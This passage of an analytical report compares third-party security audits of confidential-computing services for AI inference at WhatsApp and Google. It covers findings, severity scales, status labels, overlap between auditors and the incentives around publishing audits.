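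| Private AI Compute, Anderson and colleagues | April to September 2025 | 100 person-days by ten consultants | Documents, source code and demonstrations by Google | The AMD-based platform, the phone apps, the code of Google's ALTS protocol |
| Confidential Space, NCC Group | Summer 2022 | No figure in the summary | Source code and container images | None named in the summary |
| Confidential Space, Pey and colleagues | 5 May to 2 June 2025 | 34 person-days by three consultants | Source code, documents and a running system | Intel's TDX technology |

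The results, by severity:

| Review | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Trail of Bits | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 resolved, 4 partially resolved, 8 unresolved |
| WhatsApp, Bakos Lang and colleagues | 0 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 risk accepted |
| Private AI Compute, Anderson and colleagues | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | All "Reported" |
| Confidential Space, NCC Group, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing to fix |
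| Confidential Space, Pey and colleagues, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | All "Reported" |

Twelve engineer-weeks are about 60 working days, so Trail of Bits spent roughly half as long on WhatsApp as NCC Group. It recorded a third more findings, but this is weak evidence of greater skill because the firms differ in what they count as a finding.

Of the 100 days spent on the Private AI Compute audit, 15 went to the public summary. The rest went to the architecture (21 days), the encrypted connections (20) and other components such as the relay and the software log (44). Auditors spend even less time checking repairs. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days checking the 20 findings that Meta had fully or partly repaired, or about two hours each. It checked only specific pieces of code and settings, so it could have missed a repair that caused problems elsewhere.

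### Confidential Space: from no findings to twelve

In 2022, NCC Group found no vulnerabilities in the parts of Confidential Space it examined in the time allotted. In 2025, it recorded 12 issues and listed two more that turned out to be false positives.

By 2025 the product ran on Intel TDX, used an Intel service to check attestation and could fetch data from Amazon's cloud, so there was more to examine. The 2025 team also recorded advice on hardening, and five of the 12 issues are categorized as "Security Improvement Opportunity". The product therefore hadn't necessarily become less secure.

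Most of the low-risk issues concern how far attackers could get once they had broken in. For example, AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what each program may do, was switched on in the CVM but had no rules, so it restricted nothing. The container shared its user accounts with the rest of the CVM, so anyone who escaped from it as administrator would have controlled the whole CVM. Pey and colleagues rated this issue low-risk because each CVM runs only one container, which can already read the confidential data.

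Three of the seven low-risk findings closely resemble those in the WhatsApp review. They concern weak kernel settings, programs without standard memory protections, and services that run with administrator rights. Builders of CVMs may be carrying over habits from ordinary Linux servers. The similarity could also arise because Carles Pey worked on both reviews, and reviewers tend to find the problems they have learned to look for.

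The most important warning concerns the rule that a data owner writes in Amazon's cloud, specifying which attested programs may receive the data. Confidential Space has a debug version that allows remote login. If the rule doesn't require the production version, the program's operator could run it in the debug version and get at the data. Pey and colleagues write that no existing control prevents this, and they advise customers to require the production marker explicitly. The warning appears only in their threat model and recommendations, not among the 12 findings, presumably because the mistake would be the customer's and not Google's.

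They also conclude that the outside attestation service and Amazon's storage remove the need to trust Google implicitly. This conclusion assumes that TDX is secure, but researchers have since forged TDX attestation using equipment attached to the server's memory.

### Two firms, one system

The WhatsApp audits allow a rare comparison of two auditors. Meta engaged NCC Group in late January 2025, and Trail of Bits started on 3 February. NCC Group worked from copies of the code made at the start of its review, so both firms saw nearly the same system.

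Their lists contain 49 findings in total. Comparing the details gives six clear matches:

| Weakness | Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phones got the gateway's encryption key from Meta | Medium, resolved | Medium, fixed |
| Proofs that software was approved never expired | Informational, resolved | Medium, fixed |
| The app read the firmware's patch level from the wrong place | High, resolved | Low, fixed |
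| The app accepted any AMD chip | High, partially resolved | Low, not fixed |
| Nothing checked which log a proof came from | High, resolved | Low, fixed |
| Message length was visible | Low, unresolved | Informational, risk accepted |

That leaves 43 separate weaknesses, of which Trail of Bits alone reported 22, NCC Group alone reported 15, and both reported six. Both firms also criticised the settings file on the host's disk and the lifetime of the server's credentials, but they described different problems with each. Counting these two pairs of findings as matches gives eight shared weaknesses out of 41.

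The titles of audit findings are a poor guide to which findings match. "Remote attestation lacks freshness guarantees" and "Missing Freshness Check on Transparency Proof" sound alike but concern different checks. NCC Group's finding about unknown AMD chips is titled "OHAI Proxy Security Impacts TEE Remote Attestation", which mentions neither chips nor ownership. heise online's *Writing Help*, a news story on WhatsApp's writing aid, credits only Trail of Bits with discovering that attestation was not tied to Meta's own processors.

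NCC Group's findings clearly matched only three of the eight weaknesses that Trail of Bits rated high. They did not include the missing check of the graphics chips or the hardware tables through which the host could run code. Even so, Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group wrote that they had "sufficient access to establish high confidence". Trail of Bits missed the unnecessary network card, one of NCC Group's three medium-risk findings. It also didn't report that the app accepted servers that supplied no proof of approval.

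Some of these differences have an ordinary explanation:

- **Scope.** Trail of Bits didn't review the log filter, where NCC Group recorded two findings.
- **What counts as a finding.** NCC Group discussed the older TLS version, the lack of reproducible builds and the weak structure of the public log, but recorded none of them as findings. Trail of Bits recorded all three.
- **Timing.** NCC Group's scope included the new boot software with which Meta closed the hardware-table hole, so its reviewers may have seen the repaired version. Its report also says that blinding prevents Meta from tracking people with specially made tokens. Trail of Bits had found a way to do exactly that, which Meta then fixed.

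These reasons don't explain everything, because the network card showed up in the output of a running machine, and Trail of Bits had running machines and even modified the hypervisor.

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Trail of Bits found six of NCC Group's 21 weaknesses, or 29%. If it found 29% of all the weaknesses there were, its 28 findings point to a total of

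28 × 21 ÷ 6 = 98

and the two firms together found fewer than half of them. With eight matches the estimate falls to about 74.

This crude calculation assumes that both firms had the same scope and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Differences in scope make the result too high, and obvious flaws that any auditor would notice make it too low. Many of the weaknesses would also be minor. Still, with so little overlap, the two lists together were probably incomplete, and a second firm clearly added a lot.

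### Why the same flaw gets different ratings

The firms gave the same rating to only one of the six shared weaknesses. Trail of Bits rated four of the others higher than NCC Group did and one lower. The ratings differ partly because the firms' scales measure different things.

Trail of Bits rates each finding separately for severity and difficulty. A high-severity flaw could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences, while a medium-severity one puts user information at risk. Low severity covers small risks and those the client hasn't called important. A low-difficulty flaw can be exploited with public tools, a medium-difficulty one requires a custom-made attack, and a high-difficulty one requires privileged access or further weaknesses. The patch-level finding is rated high for both severity and difficulty.

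NCC Group combines impact, exploitability and other factors into one overall risk rating. That is why the patch-level flaw is rated "High" in one report and "Low" in the other, though the firms largely agreed about it.

NCC Group doesn't use a fixed formula to combine impact and exploitability into an overall risk rating. Bakos Lang and colleagues gave both the unnecessary network card and the service with administrator rights a medium impact and a low exploitability, but rated the overall risk medium for the network card and low for the service.

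Both scales are poorly suited to a system meant to resist its own operator. Under NCC Group's definitions, a flaw is highly exploitable only if attackers need no special permissions, and one that requires privileged access has medium exploitability at most. A dishonest engineer at the operator, the main threat to these services, already has privileged access, so attacks that rely on it can't get the top exploitability rating. That may be one reason none of NCC Group's four reviews contains a high-risk finding.

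Trail of Bits' auditors rated the settings-file attack as medium difficulty, although it requires control of the host. If they had applied their difficulty scale literally, they would have rated almost every insider attack as high difficulty.

The severity scale also gives more weight to harm to many people than to harm to one. All three findings about targeting a specific user through keys or tokens are rated medium, though such targeting may be the most important risk for a journalist or a politician.

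### Why the status column needs reading

CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues that Trail of Bits identified before the feature's release, but the same article later says that Meta resolved most of them. The confusion may come from Trail of Bits' blog post about the audit, which begins by mentioning several vulnerabilities, "all of which Meta has patched".

According to the audit's fix table, two of the eight high-severity findings were only partially resolved. One was the acceptance of any AMD chip, and the other was the software images that outsiders can't rebuild. Three of the four low-severity findings were unresolved.

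An audit report's summary can be wrong. Trail of Bits states in its executive summary that findings 19, 20 and 21 have been resolved, but its detailed list marks finding 19, about the hash of Meta's private files, as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for not fixing it. The count of findings by severity agrees with the detailed list, so the error is probably in the summary.

The Private AI Compute report has a similar mismatch. Its summary rates denial of service as low, but that rating covers two findings that Anderson and colleagues rate as medium in their table.

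Even an accurate label leaves questions open:

| Label | Firm | What it covered in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | NCC Group | Usually a change to the code. One finding, about network links missing from Meta's diagrams, counted as fixed once a draft white paper mentioned NVIDIA's service |
| Risk accepted | NCC Group | For message length, the retest note says "Not Fixed" and the table says "Risk Accepted" |
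| Unresolved | Trail of Bits | Problems that Meta was working on, such as protection against quantum computers, as well as risks it was content to leave |
| Reported | NCC Group | The firm told the operator, and the report records no retest |

Bakos Lang and colleagues marked the administrator-rights problem at WhatsApp as fixed while noting that the container meant to solve it "is being added".

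### Who pays and who decides what the public sees

The operator hired the auditors in all five cases, so it could influence what they examined, when they worked and what they judged the system against. For example, NCC Group judged WhatsApp against Meta's own assurances, and the first of Trail of Bits' ten questions was whether the system met Meta's design goals.

The operator can also influence publication. Trail of Bits made its WhatsApp report public at Meta's request, according to the report's closing notice. The notice lists the firm's publications page as the only authoritative source, since copies elsewhere may have been altered. That page lists all 28 findings with their severity, but not whether Meta fixed them.

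Anderson and colleagues gave Google private reports on their detailed reviews and published only a summary. The summary describes some findings in a single sentence. It also includes a section in which Google replies to the findings and lists its future plans.

Published audits include serious criticism of clients. Trail of Bits recorded eight high-severity flaws in a flagship privacy product, and NCC Group wrote that Google as an organisation could expose its users' data. The greater problem is selective publication, because if a client dislikes a report and never asks for its release, the public may not learn that the audit took place.

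The pool of auditors is small. Five of the eight people who wrote NCC Group's WhatsApp report also worked on its report for Google, and Trail of Bits has since reviewed Google's service too. Reviewers who have seen one such system can recognise its mistakes in the next, but they can also miss the same problems at each client.

### Six months from draft to publication

When Meta introduced the service in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), auditors were still checking repairs:

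| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Trail of Bits delivers its draft report to Meta |
| 10–22 April 2025 | NCC Group records its retests |
| 28 April 2025 | Trail of Bits delivers its first fix review |
| 29 April 2025 | Meta announces the service |
| 22–23 May 2025 | Trail of Bits checks further repairs to four high-severity findings |
| 26 August 2025 | Date on both firms' final reports |
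| 7 April 2026 | Trail of Bits publishes its blog post about the audit |

Sources disagree about when the Trail of Bits report became public. CyberInsider gives 7 April 2026, the date of the blog post. A heise online story on the release of the writing aid describes both reports as already published, and Trail of Bits' library dates the review to August 2025. The report most likely became public in late August 2025 and drew wider attention only after the blog post.

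Delaying publication lets the operator fix vulnerabilities before the public reads about them, but readers then learn about the system as it was half a year earlier. In WhatsApp's case, Meta was still changing the code while the auditors worked.

The first version of Meta's own description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), is dated 10 June 2025, and Meta revised it in March and October 2026. The current version has a section on a "package loader". This may be the finished form of a feature that Trail of Bits saw only as a proposal, which would load applications into the CVM separately from its base software.

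A reader can tell how old an audit is only if it names the version it covers. Pey and colleagues give the exact release of Google's launcher program, and Anderson and colleagues give the exact public version of the Oak Session code, so anyone can compare those with today's software. The WhatsApp fixes carry Meta's internal change numbers, such as D71515247, which outsiders can't look up.

### Guidance for reviewers

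Several reports suggest ways to improve later reviews. Trail of Bits wanted Meta to publish tools that would let researchers download a CVM image, run it on an ordinary cloud service and compare its measurement with the public log. It also wanted automatic tools to collect and archive everything in the log. Bakos Lang and colleagues asked for a precise framework for repeated reviews of Meta's private models and prompts, so that each new reviewer would check the same things.

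Manually tracing a running program back to its source code was cumbersome for anyone new to Google's systems. Anderson and colleagues suggested regular automatic spot checks and a single tool for the whole tracing process. They also recommended tests of the running system to confirm that the designed protections work in practice, and a separate outside review of the logging rules.

The threat model by Pey and colleagues could serve as a template. It lists 13 things worth protecting, 11 places to attack, eight protections, six zones with different levels of trust and three kinds of attacker, then works through five threats. Listing the protections that apply to each threat made it clear that the debug-version problem had none.

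*Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), gives more general guidance on design principles and security risks. It appeared too late for Trail of Bits' main review of WhatsApp in February 2025.

It also has a wider aim than the WhatsApp audits. Anthropic puts the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, first among its reasons for using the technology. Irregular names both the weights and the privacy of users' data. WhatsApp's summariser was an openly available model, so nobody had a reason to steal it. When a company's main model is secret, an auditor has to check whether the TEE protects users from the company and the weights from thieves.

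Users are safest when outsiders can inspect everything that runs in the TEE, but a company that wants to keep its model secret won't publish it. Users then depend on commissioned auditors, as they do for Meta's private output guard.
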